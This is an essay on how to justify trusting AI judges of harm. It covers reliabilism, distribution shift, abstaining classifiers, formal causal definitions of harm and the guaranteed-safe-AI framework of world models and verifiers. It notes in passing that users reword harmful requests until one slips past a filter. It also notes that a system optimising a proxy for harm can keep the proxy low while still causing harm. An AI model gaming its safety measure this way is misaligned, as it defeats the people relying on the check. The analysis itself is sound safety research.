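- Computer-based scientific practice concerns whether the algorithm incorporates what experts know about the subject. For a judge that screens advice about medicines, pharmacists could help write the policy and label the difficult doses.
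- The social construction of reliability covers debate, replication and testing by people other than the developers. Outside researchers could publish harmful requests that a judge had missed, and users could appeal when it blocked harmless ones.

Durán's main example of why technical performance isn't enough is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 ID photographs, including about 1,120 of people with no convictions. Given one photograph from each group, the network would rank the pair correctly about 95% of the time (a score of 0.954 on a standard measure). When Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it hadn't simply memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Criminality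 depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to any established knowledge about them.

A reliabilist may not be able to say this. If the network were right about 95% of new faces, Goldman's theory would seem to justify believing it, however little criminology went into it. Durán's conclusion makes more sense if the missing expertise is a reason to doubt that the accuracy would last, and Durán does doubt that it would hold up on a larger and more diverse set of photographs. The same doubt applies to a judge of harm. Harm depends partly on consent, rights and circumstances, and a judge could match thousands of labels using features of the text that have little to do with them.

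Outside debate can reveal problems that good engineering misses. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical knowledge for possible treatments, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a candidate for treating COVID-19. Other scientists then warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and the team behind the finding largely accepted this. Durán reports that further laboratory tests supported the original suggestion.

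Durán doesn't say how to weigh the indicators against each other or what to do when they conflict. So computational reliabilism is more like a list of questions to ask about a judge than a test it can pass. It also inherits the difficulties of reliabilism in general. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) counts reliabilism among the leading theories of justification despite its well-known problems.

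### Reliable over which cases?

A process is reliable only over some class of cases, and every verdict belongs to many classes. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 97% of all requests, 80% of those in Welsh, and 60% of Welsh questions about medicines. Someone asks about insulin in Welsh and the judge returns "harmless". Each of the three percentages is a correct measure of the judge's reliability. If the class is narrowed to this one request, the judge is either 100% or 0% reliable, and being justified becomes the same as being right.

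Philosophers call this the generality problem. PhilPapers' *the generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of someone's belief that they are looking at a computer. The belief comes from visual perception, but also from visual perception in good conditions, and from visual perception in good conditions at that place and time. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that a full reliabilist theory must be clear enough about which processes are relevant. In a phrase that Olsson quotes, they call the theory "radically incomplete" if it has no principled way of choosing them.

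Distribution shift turns this into a practical problem. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides shifts into three kinds, and a judge of harm can face all of them. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, for example when a filter built for chat messages starts screening computer commands. In label shift, the share of harmful cases changes, as in the earlier example of a judge tuned on a test set that was half harmful. In concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. A question about a common chemical may be harmless until somebody publishes a way to make a weapon from it, and earlier test results then apply to a different task.

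The failure of the first Ariane 5 rocket is an example from ordinary software. Engineers reused code that had worked properly on the Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the Ariane 5's first flight, its horizontal velocity exceeded the largest number the code could store, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. The code was reliable for Ariane 4 flights, but the engineers needed to know whether it would be reliable for Ariane 5 flights.

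The most promising reply is to fix the class in advance, according to how people will use the judge. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) quotes the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who argues that saying how reliable a process is requires a method for determining the range of cases. Durán also accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, although reports suggest that the company exaggerated it. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnoses. (Disagreeing with local clinicians isn't the same as being wrong, but it does mean that success in one country was poor evidence of agreement in another.)

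This reply seems good enough for engineering. A developer can claim that a judge is reliable for English chat messages from adults, and then test that claim. The reply doesn't solve the philosophical problem, because somebody still has to choose the class, and a developer who chooses it after seeing the results can make almost any judge look good. The reply also gives no guidance about requests outside the class, which a deployed judge will receive.

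### Right by luck

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that a judge may not deserve trust even if it is reliable in the right setting. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that rarely reports it will nearly always be right, even if its outputs have little or no connection to the disease. The model is accurate because the disease is rare, just as the earlier judge that passed every request was accurate because harmful requests were rare.

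A reliabilist can deal with this by measuring errors on sick and healthy patients separately. But Vandenburgh gives a harder case, in which a model distinguishes the two groups for a bad reason. Researchers trained a model to detect COVID-19 from chest x-rays, taking the negative x-rays from one collection and the positive ones from another. The collections differed in how much space appeared above the patients' shoulders, and the model partly relied on this difference. A harm judge could fail similarly if its harmful examples came mostly from a forum where people type in lower case. It might do very well in tests and then judge the same requests harmless once somebody added capital letters.

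Vandenburgh compares such verdicts to a stopped clock that shows 8:14. Someone who looks at it at 8:14 has a true and reasonable belief about the time but doesn't know the time, because they would have believed the same thing a minute later. Many philosophers explain this with a safety condition, which says that a belief counts as knowledge only if it couldn't easily have been false. A model's output meets this condition if it would also be true in similar situations where the model gives the same output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this kind of local reliability from global reliability, which is how often a process is right across all or many of its uses.

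Vandenburgh uses a hypothetical court case to explain why anyone should want knowledge when they could settle for high accuracy. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus company operates 80% of the buses in the city. Blaming Blue Bus would be right 80% of the time in such cases, but most people think a court shouldn't hold the company liable on this evidence alone. Vandenburgh thinks this is because people shouldn't stop inquiring, or act on a belief, until they have knowledge.

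That standard is probably too strict to apply to everything a harm judge does. Sending a suspicious request to a human reviewer is reasonable even if the flag is only statistical evidence, because the purpose of the review is to investigate further. Reporting a user to the police is much more like holding Blue Bus liable, so it matters whether the verdict depended on what the user asked for or on how they typed it.

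Some reliabilists reply that a model's use of irrelevant features matters only if it causes mistakes in practice. Vandenburgh concedes part of this with a small example. A model has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1, and it also receives an irrelevant number *y*, also 0 or 1. It calculates *x* + 0.3*xy* and answers "1" if the total is more than 0.5. When *x* is 0 the total is 0, and when *x* is 1 the total is 1 or 1.3, so the answer is always right. The irrelevant number affects the calculation but can't change the verdict. The relevant test is therefore whether the verdict changes when an irrelevant feature does, such as the background of a photograph or the capitalization of a request.

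Vandenburgh requires robustness only to the shifts and attacks that people can expect where they use the model. People can know that an animal at an ordinary zoo is a zebra, even if they couldn't tell it from a mule carefully painted with stripes. Similarly, a COVID-19 detector that mistakes SARS for COVID-19 may be fine in a hospital that almost never sees SARS. But where SARS is common, even the detector's correct diagnoses fall short of knowledge, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. The condition is therefore quite demanding for a public chatbot's filter, because some users will reword harmful requests until one gets through.

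### Checking a judge against other judges

Testers need correct verdicts to check whether a judge of harm is reliable, and those verdicts come from people or models who also have no definition of harm. Durán and Formanek face the general form of this problem. They require the methods that establish a simulation's reliability to be reliable too, and admit they can't say where this chain of requirements ends.

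A strict reliabilist doesn't have to face a regress of justification. As Olsson explains, the regress starts only if knowledge requires a justified belief, which then needs another justified belief to support it, and reliabilists don't assume this. If the labellers are reliable, then beliefs that rest on their labels are fine. But a company deciding whether to deploy a judge still wants to know whether the labellers are reliable. PhilPapers lists a related objection, bootstrapping or "easy knowledge", among the four most discussed problems for reliabilism. For example, if you compared a judge's verdicts with its own verdicts, you would find that it was always right, but you would have learned nothing about its reliability.

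Checking against another judge is better, provided it works differently. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other modelled whole populations and the travel between them. Agreement between the two is some evidence that the result doesn't come from a quirk of either. Durán and Formanek follow the philosopher Michael Weisberg in asking for models that differ in structure, so changing a model's settings wouldn't count.

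If three judges each miss 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same request only once in 1,000 harmful requests. If they always make the same mistakes, all three will miss one in 10. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and often from similar labels, so their agreement is likely to be much weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

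Clear cases provide another way to test a judge without a definition of harm. Almost everyone agrees that beating a stranger for fun is harmful and that asking for a soup recipe isn't, so a judge that gets such cases wrong is unreliable. This is an external check, but it works much better for rejecting bad judges than for approving good ones, because getting easy cases right is weak evidence that a judge will get disputed ones right.

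Later outcomes can also mislead, although they look more independent because whether a patient died isn't a matter of opinion. Durán discusses a model that predicted the risk to patients with pneumonia and rated those with asthma as low-risk. The prediction matched the data, but only because hospitals had given asthmatic patients more intensive care. Using the model to decide who could safely go home would have endangered the asthmatic patients. A filter creates a similar gap in its own record, because nobody finds out what would have happened if it had allowed a request it blocked. Outcomes also need interpreting. The record of the man at the roller machine shows that he survived and lost both legs, but a person still has to judge that the amputation was right.

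These checks can fail together. Into the 1980s, many doctors operated on newborn babies with little or no pain relief because they thought that babies hardly felt pain. Those doctors would have labeled the practice harmless, a second panel of doctors would have agreed, and most of the babies survived. Doctors changed their minds partly because of a different kind of evidence, including measurements of stress hormones during surgery. People can therefore find errors in their judgments about harm without first defining it, but they need evidence that doesn't share the error, and nobody can be sure in advance what that evidence will be.

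### Declining to give a verdict

Even a well-tested judge must assess each request without a correct answer to check against. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that if the correct answer were available at that moment, the prediction would be redundant. One way to make individual verdicts more trustworthy is to let the system decline to judge when its evidence is poor.

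An early proposal came from Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*. They argued that high average accuracy can't justify a single prediction, and they built "epistemic classifiers" that look for support among the training examples. If such a system judged harm, it would work like this:

1. An ordinary neural network gives a verdict on a new request, say "harmful".
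2. The system takes the network's internal numbers for the request at a few chosen layers, usually between one and three. At each layer, it finds the training examples whose numbers lie within a set distance.
3. It collects the labels of all these neighbours. If any of the chosen layers has no neighbours, it treats the request as having no support at all.
4. It compares the labels with the verdict. If every neighbour is labelled "harmful", it outputs "I know". If some are labelled "harmful" and others "harmless", it outputs "I may know". If there is no support, or none of the neighbours has the same label as the verdict, it outputs "I don't know".

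The last two outputs call for different responses. "I don't know" usually means the request is unlike anything in the training data. "I may know" means similar requests have had different labels, and sometimes no amount of training would help. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that two cases with the same features can belong to different classes because the features leave something out. A nurse and a poisoner might type the same question about a lethal dose, and a judge that sees only the question can't tell them apart.

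If the set distance is close to zero, the system finds no neighbours and always outputs "I don't know". If it is very large, every request has neighbours of both kinds and the output is always "I may know". Virani and colleagues chose the distance that gave the largest share of "I know" outputs on a separate set of examples. On artificial data, this share fell from nearly 100% to about 44% as they made the two classes overlap more.

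They also compared the method with a simpler rule that accepts a verdict whenever the network's confidence is high enough. On ordinary images of handwritten digits, the simpler rule accepted 62% and one version of the new method accepted 59%, and both were right more than 99% of the time on the images they accepted. The researchers then altered the images to fool the network. The simpler rule accepted 85% of the altered images and was right about fewer than 3% of those, while the new method accepted essentially none. The new method did worse on altered traffic signs, accepting 14% and getting nearly all of those wrong.

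The biggest difficulty Virani and colleagues report is that distance between numbers may not match difference in meaning, especially in the early layers. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" look alike, but one is about software and the other a snake. The method also doesn't check the labels. If the labellers consistently misjudged some kind of request, the neighbours would all have the same wrong label and the system would output "I know".

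A more recent approach is to train a second model to predict where the first will fail. In one example from *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), a classifier that was as good as possible on its original data is applied to new data with five classes. Its chance of being right falls steadily from 100% to 20% as one feature increases, and the second model can learn this pattern. In another example, the new labels are wrong at random, so there is no pattern to learn.

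### Justification for the system and for its user

An output of "I know" means that the training examples support the verdict, but not that the person reading it is justified in believing it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, criticise computational reliabilism for attributing reliability to the computer alone. The process that produces a person's belief also includes how that person interprets the output. Their example is a robot whose screen displays "door, 100%". A novice may take this to mean that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the robot's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another.

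A user can also be justified in trusting a system that has no beliefs. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, and Schmidt and Blatt are sceptical. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes a view on which people can treat a stop-sign detector's output as evidence of a stop sign without supposing that the output is about stop signs in any deeper sense. Someone who has seen good test results for a harm judge can likewise treat its flags as evidence of harm, as a doctor treats a thermometer reading as evidence of fever.

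The evidence the user needs depends partly on the stakes. Remembering that your bank is open on Saturdays may be enough if a mistake would cost you a small fee, but if a mistake would be disastrous, you would need to check the opening hours. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that a process should have to produce a higher rate of true beliefs to count as reliable when the moral stakes are higher. A judge good enough to sort rude comments may therefore not be good enough to screen questions about explosives.

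Humphreys goes further and argues that a single terrible mistake can be a reason to stop calling a system reliable, even if it barely changes the error rate. Durán replies that such mistakes happen when one of the reliability indicators is inadequate, incorrect or missing. This gives people something to investigate before they abandon the system. It is less useful for preventing the mistake, because a missing indicator is easiest to notice afterward.

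Sometimes the user is an expert who disagrees with the system. A reliabilist would defer to whichever of them is more reliable, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that in many high-stakes settings nobody knows which one is. This will be common in judgments of harm, where the expert's verdict may be the only standard for measuring the reliability of either.

Most users aren't experts and can't assess a judge themselves. Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them, using a list of the system's main components, the design choices behind it and the problems its developers expect. Certifiers should also examine how people use the system and what training they need. A certificate could give an ordinary user a good reason to trust a judge of harm, but the certifier would have to test the judge against somebody's verdicts, so the user would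 be relying on those verdicts too.

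## Formal theory: attempts to define harm

If harm had a formal definition, a machine could check a case against it without needing anyone's verdict. Philosophers have proposed many definitions, and since 2022 computer scientists have expressed some of them mathematically.

### Worse off than otherwise

The most widely accepted definition is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The man at the roller machine would have died without the amputation, so on this account the surgeons didn't harm him overall. The account also recognizes harm to people who remain well off, such as a lottery winner who is still rich after a thief takes half the prize.

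In 2012, the philosopher Ben Bradley considered two kinds of counterexample to the account very serious. One is preemption, in which one cause acts just before another that would have done the same damage. Bradley imagines that Batman dies of a heart attack and a flaming cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack didn't harm him, which seems wrong. It similarly implies that a military drone that bombed a refugee camp by mistake did no harm if rebels were about to kill everyone in the camp.

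Defining harm as making someone worse off than he would otherwise have been also counts failures to benefit as harm. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin is worse off than if he had received the clubs, so the definition implies that Batman harmed him. An AI system judged this way would count as harming people constantly, because it could nearly always have done more for somebody. Bradley concluded that harm was a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions.

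### Adding causes and a default

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) try to rescue the concept of harm with causal models. A causal model describes a situation with variables and equations for how some variables determine others. To see what would have happened if someone had acted differently, you set the variable for their action to a new value, leave the other equations unchanged and recalculate.

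The model also needs two numbers that ordinary causal models lack. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, which measures how good it is for the person concerned. There is also a default utility, roughly the level that the person can normally expect. An event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- H1: The utility of the actual outcome is below the default.
- H2: The event, rather than some alternative event, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

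H2 uses a contrastive idea of causation, in which one thing *rather than another* causes one outcome *rather than another*. This has three conditions of its own:

- AC1: The event and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: The other outcome would have happened if the alternative event had replaced the actual one while some set of other variables kept their actual values. The set can be empty.
- AC3: The event contains no irrelevant parts. "He struck a match while wearing a blue shirt" is not a cause of the fire, because striking the match is enough.

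When the set of variables held fixed is empty, AC2 is the legal "but for" test, which an event passes if the outcome would have been different without it. The counterfactual comparative account uses only this test. AC2 handles preemption by allowing other variables to be held fixed.

In Batman's case, let *H* stand for the heart attack, *C* for the cannonball hitting him, *S* for his heart stopping, *K* for the cannonball killing him and *D* for his death. Each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. His heart stops if he has the heart attack (*S* = *H*). The cannonball kills him if it hits him while his heart is still beating (*K* = *C* and not *S*). He dies if his heart stops or the cannonball kills him (*D* = *S* or *K*). In the actual case, *H*, *C*, *S* and *D* are all 1, and *K* is 0.

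1. Remove the heart attack and hold nothing fixed. His heart keeps beating, so the cannonball kills him and *D* is still 1. The but-for test finds no cause and therefore no harm.
2. Remove the heart attack and hold *K* at 0, its actual value. Now nothing kills him and *D* is 0, so AC2 is satisfied.
3. Being alive is better for Batman than being dead, so H2 is satisfied. If the default is that he is alive, H1 is satisfied too, and the heart attack harmed him.

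The default explains why Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs. Robin had no reason to expect any clubs, so his default utility is that of having none. He isn't below that default, so H1 fails. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs at the start of every season, the default might include the clubs, and Batman would then harm Robin by keeping them.

Beckers and colleagues add a third condition, H3, for what they call strict harm. The actual outcome must be no better than the outcome the alternative would have produced with nothing held fixed. Their example is a self-driving car with a stationary car in its path. The system allows its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, but it will crash in 8, so it steers into a safety fence and injures him. Hitting the other car would have injured him much more severely. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, steering into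 the fence harmed him, but not strictly, because doing nothing would have been worse.

Bob disagrees, saying he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes alerting him as an option, the car did strictly harm him. The manufacturer and Bob can accept the same definition and still reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about what the car could have done. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle this dispute, but they think it is useful to show exactly what the two sides disagree about.

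### How much harm, and to whom

A yes-or-no definition of harm can't help someone choose the least harmful of several options. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) therefore defines an amount of harm. Each alternative is assigned the default utility or the utility of the outcome it would have produced, whichever is lower, minus the utility of the actual outcome. The harm is the largest of these differences, or zero if none is positive.

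Suppose Alice's restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is 20%, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100. The default utility is then 0.2. If Alice has only $5 and tips all of it, the harm is zero, because she couldn't have done better. If she tips $1 instead, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more causes no harm, whereas maximising the waiter's utility would require her to tip all $30.

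When the outcome is uncertain, the simplest method is to average the harm over the possible outcomes, but the result depends heavily on the default. Consider a patient who can stay on a medicine that keeps her stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have an operation that cures her completely but has a 2% chance of killing her. If the default is full health, the medicine causes a harm of 0.5 and the operation an expected harm of 0.02. If she has got used to life on the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine causes no harm and the operation an expected harm of 0.01. Changing the default therefore changes which treatment is less harmful, even though the medical facts are the same.

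Averages also don't always match how people react to small risks. Many drivers treat the chance of a fatal crash as zero, while after the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The extra driving caused a significant rise in deaths. Beckers and colleagues allow for such reactions with a function that raises or lowers each probability before averaging. This would make the measure agree better with people's judgements, including mistaken ones.

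One formal approach to policies that affect many people is to add up the harm to each person and include a fixed penalty if any group on a list suffers much more than average. Someone has to write the list, set the penalty and decide how far above average a group's harm must be to trigger it.

One of their examples shows how easily a default can give the wrong verdict. Five patients will die without transplants, and a hospital could save them by killing a healthy passer-by for his organs. Beckers and colleagues take everyone's current state of health as the default and conclude that refusing to kill him harms nobody. This conclusion seems to follow only if a patient's "current state" includes their coming death. If it means being ill but alive, death puts each patient below the default, and the transplants would have prevented it. Refusing then meets both H1 and H2, so it harms five people.

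### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, stay closer to the counterfactual comparative account. They compare what an agent did with a default *action*, such as giving no treatment. The harm is the expected value of

max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility),

averaged over what might have happened under the default action, given everything known about what did happen. The "max" stops possible gains from cancelling out possible losses. The gains go into a separate measure of benefit.

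Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee. Richens and colleagues assume that the allergy is equally common among patients who would and wouldn't have survived untreated. For every 1,000 patients, that gives:

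| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Would have died untreated, but live | – | 300 | 400 |
| Would have lived untreated, but die | – | 0 | 100 |

The expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default action, and here both treatments save a net 300 patients. A system that only maximises survival would rank them equally, but doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. To capture this preference, Richens and colleagues multiply the harm by a number they call harm aversion and subtract the result from the utility.

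An ordinary clinical trial couldn't reveal those 100 deaths, since it would show only 500 survivors without treatment and 800 with it. The same results are consistent with treatment 2 harming anywhere from nobody, if all the allergic patients would have died anyway, to 200 in every 1,000, if they would all have lived. Richens and colleagues accept that outcome data alone can't determine how many patients the treatment harms. Doing so requires a causal model, and in this example they assumed one.

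They also applied their measure to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model based on randomised trials. The dose with the largest average improvement in symptoms was 19.3 mg a day. A lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the average improvement. "Harm" here means symptoms that are worse than they would have been without the drug, so side effects don't count unless they affect the symptom score. The result depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would have done without the drug, which nobody can observe.

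The most ambitious claim by Richens and colleagues is about "factual objectives", which score an action by the circumstances and the outcome without considering what would have happened otherwise. Most standard training uses such objectives, including scores learned from human feedback. They prove that for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes it needlessly harmful, meaning that it favours an action even though another has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Retraining under the new conditions wouldn't fix this. The proof requires at least two options besides the default, and outcomes must matter enough that the choice of action alone doesn't decide which result is better.

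The theorem shows that such a change exists, but not that it is likely, and it measures harm by the paper's own definition. Still, it shows that good labels can't protect a learned judge from every such change if the judge gives a fixed score to each combination of action, circumstances and outcome. The theorem would not apply to a judge that used a correct causal model of the new conditions to work out what would have happened otherwise.

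The two teams disagree about how much harm the treatments do. Beckers and colleagues calculate that treatment 2 harms 20% of patients and treatment 1 harms 16%. They take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every alternative. Treatment 2 causes all the deaths that follow it, because it kills patients before the disease can. Of the 20% who die after treatment 1, four-fifths would have survived with treatment 2, so giving them treatment 1 instead caused their deaths. Beckers and colleagues object to using no treatment as the default, because a doctor who treats nobody would then harm nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that the default depends on the question being asked. If a doctor neglects to give a standard treatment, that neglect should be compared with giving the treatment.

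They also offer a counterexample to the rival definition. A soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer does nothing and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier, who would have died either way. But if you hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, which is hard to accept, although holding a fact fixed in this way gave the right answer about Batman.

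Richens and colleagues handle preemption differently, by letting the user choose which causal paths to count. This avoids the bad verdict on the officer, but as Beckers and colleagues point out, it gives the user a lot of freedom to get the answer they want.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe how a definition of harm could become part of a safety guarantee. Halpern is one of the co-authors. They argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for powerful AI systems, because testers may miss serious failures and conditions may change. They propose three components instead:

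- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that an action or a system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it won't.

For the self-driving car, this might work as follows. The control system proposes steering into the fence. The world model predicts what would happen to Bob under this action and each alternative. The specification sets the utilities, a default, and the highest acceptable probability of harm. If the verifier can't prove that the action stays within this limit, a simpler backup system takes over.

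Even in this small case, the specification must be written carefully. Prohibiting all harm, as Beckers and colleagues define it, would rule out every option, because hitting the fence and hitting the other car both harm Bob. Prohibiting only strict harm would allow hitting the fence, provided that whoever built the world model had left out the option of alerting Bob.

Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition an appealing starting point but say that implementing it in a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge". They describe harm as a vague predicate with controversial edge cases. A chatbot that must never give harmful advice would need a world model covering a huge range of facts, because so many things affect whether advice turns out badly. Developers could instead use a simpler measure that usually correlates with harm, but a system that optimises hard to keep that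 measure low may find ways to do so while still causing harm. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Level 2 is a natural-language policy interpreted by an opaque AI system, the method used with gpt-oss-safeguard. At level 4, the specification is written in logic but relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts. If "harm" is one of those concepts, the proof applies to whatever the network classifies as harm, so the network's mistakes carry over into the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for a probability distribution over several specifications. Other researchers have developed this idea into ways of bounding the probability of harm when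 the meaning of "harm" is uncertain.

Every guarantee also depends on the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification over *n* steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With a 0.1% chance of error per step, the guaranteed probability is about 99% after 10 steps but only about 37% after 1,000.

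### Proofs about the world and proofs about software

Critics of the framework think this dependence prevents it from achieving its larger aims. They argue that proofs apply to symbols, and that any model of the physical world is only an approximation. Engineers formally verified a computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. They could show that its design was free of certain errors, but not that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

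The critics expect more trouble with the most serious dangers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying that the risk from a DNA sequence stays below some limit. The critics say that predicting precisely what a new virus would do would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Other sceptics complain that the framework has few convincing demonstrations, and that its plans to monitor systems for unexpected behaviour would be pointless if the guarantees were real.

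Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can be deliberately cautious, for example by giving only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature instead of predicting its actual value. If the temperature does stay below that limit, a proof that relies on the limit is sound. Supporters also present the framework as one safeguard among several, so monitoring is a sensible addition.

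For DNA synthesis, one proponent suggests that a biosafety board draw up a list of safe sequences and engineers prove that the synthesis machine can't make anything else. This seems much more practical than simulating a human body, and leaving the judgement about harm to the board makes the formal part manageable. A similar list for a chatbot would be far less useful, because people want it to say things that nobody has approved in advance.

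The cautious model is a good reply to the complaint about exactness. But a model that allows for everything a person might do with a piece of advice may rule out harm for very little advice, and the verifier would then reject nearly everything. No one yet knows whether models for settings that involve human behaviour can be both cautious enough to be true and precise enough to be useful.

Software is much easier because people can state many of its important properties exactly. When someone translates a program into another language, they can require the new program to produce the same results as the old one and to be free of particular kinds of security flaw. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even fairly simple properties of software took a lot of highly specialised work, but thought AI systems might be able to do much of it.

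Suppose an AI system proved that a software library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. The size limit would be part of the statement it proved. Memory errors are also defined precisely enough for a machine to check, so nobody would have to ask people whether a particular crash was one. But making such proofs easier to produce wouldn't make harm any easier to specify, and a library without memory errors can still be part of a program that hurts people.

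### What people still have to decide

The definition by Beckers and colleagues is fully formal, in that a machine can apply it without further judgement once it has a complete causal model with utilities and a default. Building that model requires judgement. Applying the definition could also take a long time, because the general problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as they grow, though Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small.

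Some of that judgement is about facts, and experiments can test many of the equations and probabilities, though not every claim about what would have happened to a particular person. Choosing which options to include in the model is harder. Suppose Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a fast-flowing river. If the only alternative in the model is to let Betty drown, the rescue didn't harm her. If the model also includes a rescue that leaves her arm intact, it may have harmed her. Beckers and colleagues say that reasonable people might disagree about whether such a rescue was possible.

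Assigning utilities requires deciding whose view of a good outcome counts. Beckers and colleagues suggest that the parent's utilities might be the right ones for judging whether a parent harms a child by refusing to buy ice cream. The same choice arises for a content filter when an adult asks for help with something dangerous only to themselves.

Choosing the default may require the most judgement. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life may have different defaults. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing a default, and Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default action to the user.

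Even when everyone accepts those inputs, somebody must decide how much harm to tolerate for a given benefit, because the definition of harm doesn't determine this. Richens and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that manages a risky $80 investment. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, or make a trade that is certain to add $10 to the return. If its harm aversion is below about 12, it multiplies the investment by 20. If its harm aversion is higher, it makes the trade.

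A learned judge could supply some of these inputs, for example by estimating what a patient can normally expect. Its estimates would need testing against human judgements, as its verdicts do now. But an explicit default or list of options is easier to challenge than a bare verdict of "harmful", as Bob's dispute with the manufacturer shows. Checking whether those inputs cover every case that matters is harder, and some researchers have tried to prove that no specification can cover them all.

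## Formal theory: proofs that no specification is complete

In *What is Harm?*, Young argues that no number of rules or examples could specify harm completely. Young intends the argument to cover learned judges as well as written policies, and explicitly includes learned preferences. Even infinitely many human demonstrations, Young holds, would leave the specification incomplete. If this is right, training on examples doesn't get around the difficulty of defining harm.

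Young first considers three simpler ways to specify harm. A list of harmful states fails because whether a state is harmful depends on context, as with chemotherapy. Predicting harm in advance is difficult because checking the predictions requires knowing what counts as harm, and some harms come to light only years later. A system of rules can omit a whole kind of harm. If a robot follows every rule and still causes psychological harm, its makers can reply that the rules didn't cover it. These objections are reasonable, but they apply only to particular specifications. Young then uses information theory to argue that every specification must fail.

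### Young's theorem

Entropy measures how uncertain an answer is before you see it. If a share *b* of cases is harmful, the entropy of the correct verdict *O* is

*H*(*O*) = −*b* log₂ *b* − (1 − *b*) log₂(1 − *b*),

measured in bits. When half the cases are harmful, it is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. When 1% are harmful it is only about 0.08 bits, because "harmless" is nearly always the right guess.

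Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty goes away, on average, when you learn something else. Young uses the letter *I* both for mutual information and for the specification, which is easiest to think of here as the verdict that the specification gives on a case. Then

*I*(*O*;*I*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O*|*I*),

where *H*(*O*|*I*) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the specification's verdict. Young's theorem is that *I*(*O*;*I*) < *H*(*O*), so some uncertainty always remains.

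In Young's proof sketch, harm is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would fully determine which cases are harmful. Young takes these statements to be contradictory and concludes that no specification is perfect, just as no map contains all the information about its territory.

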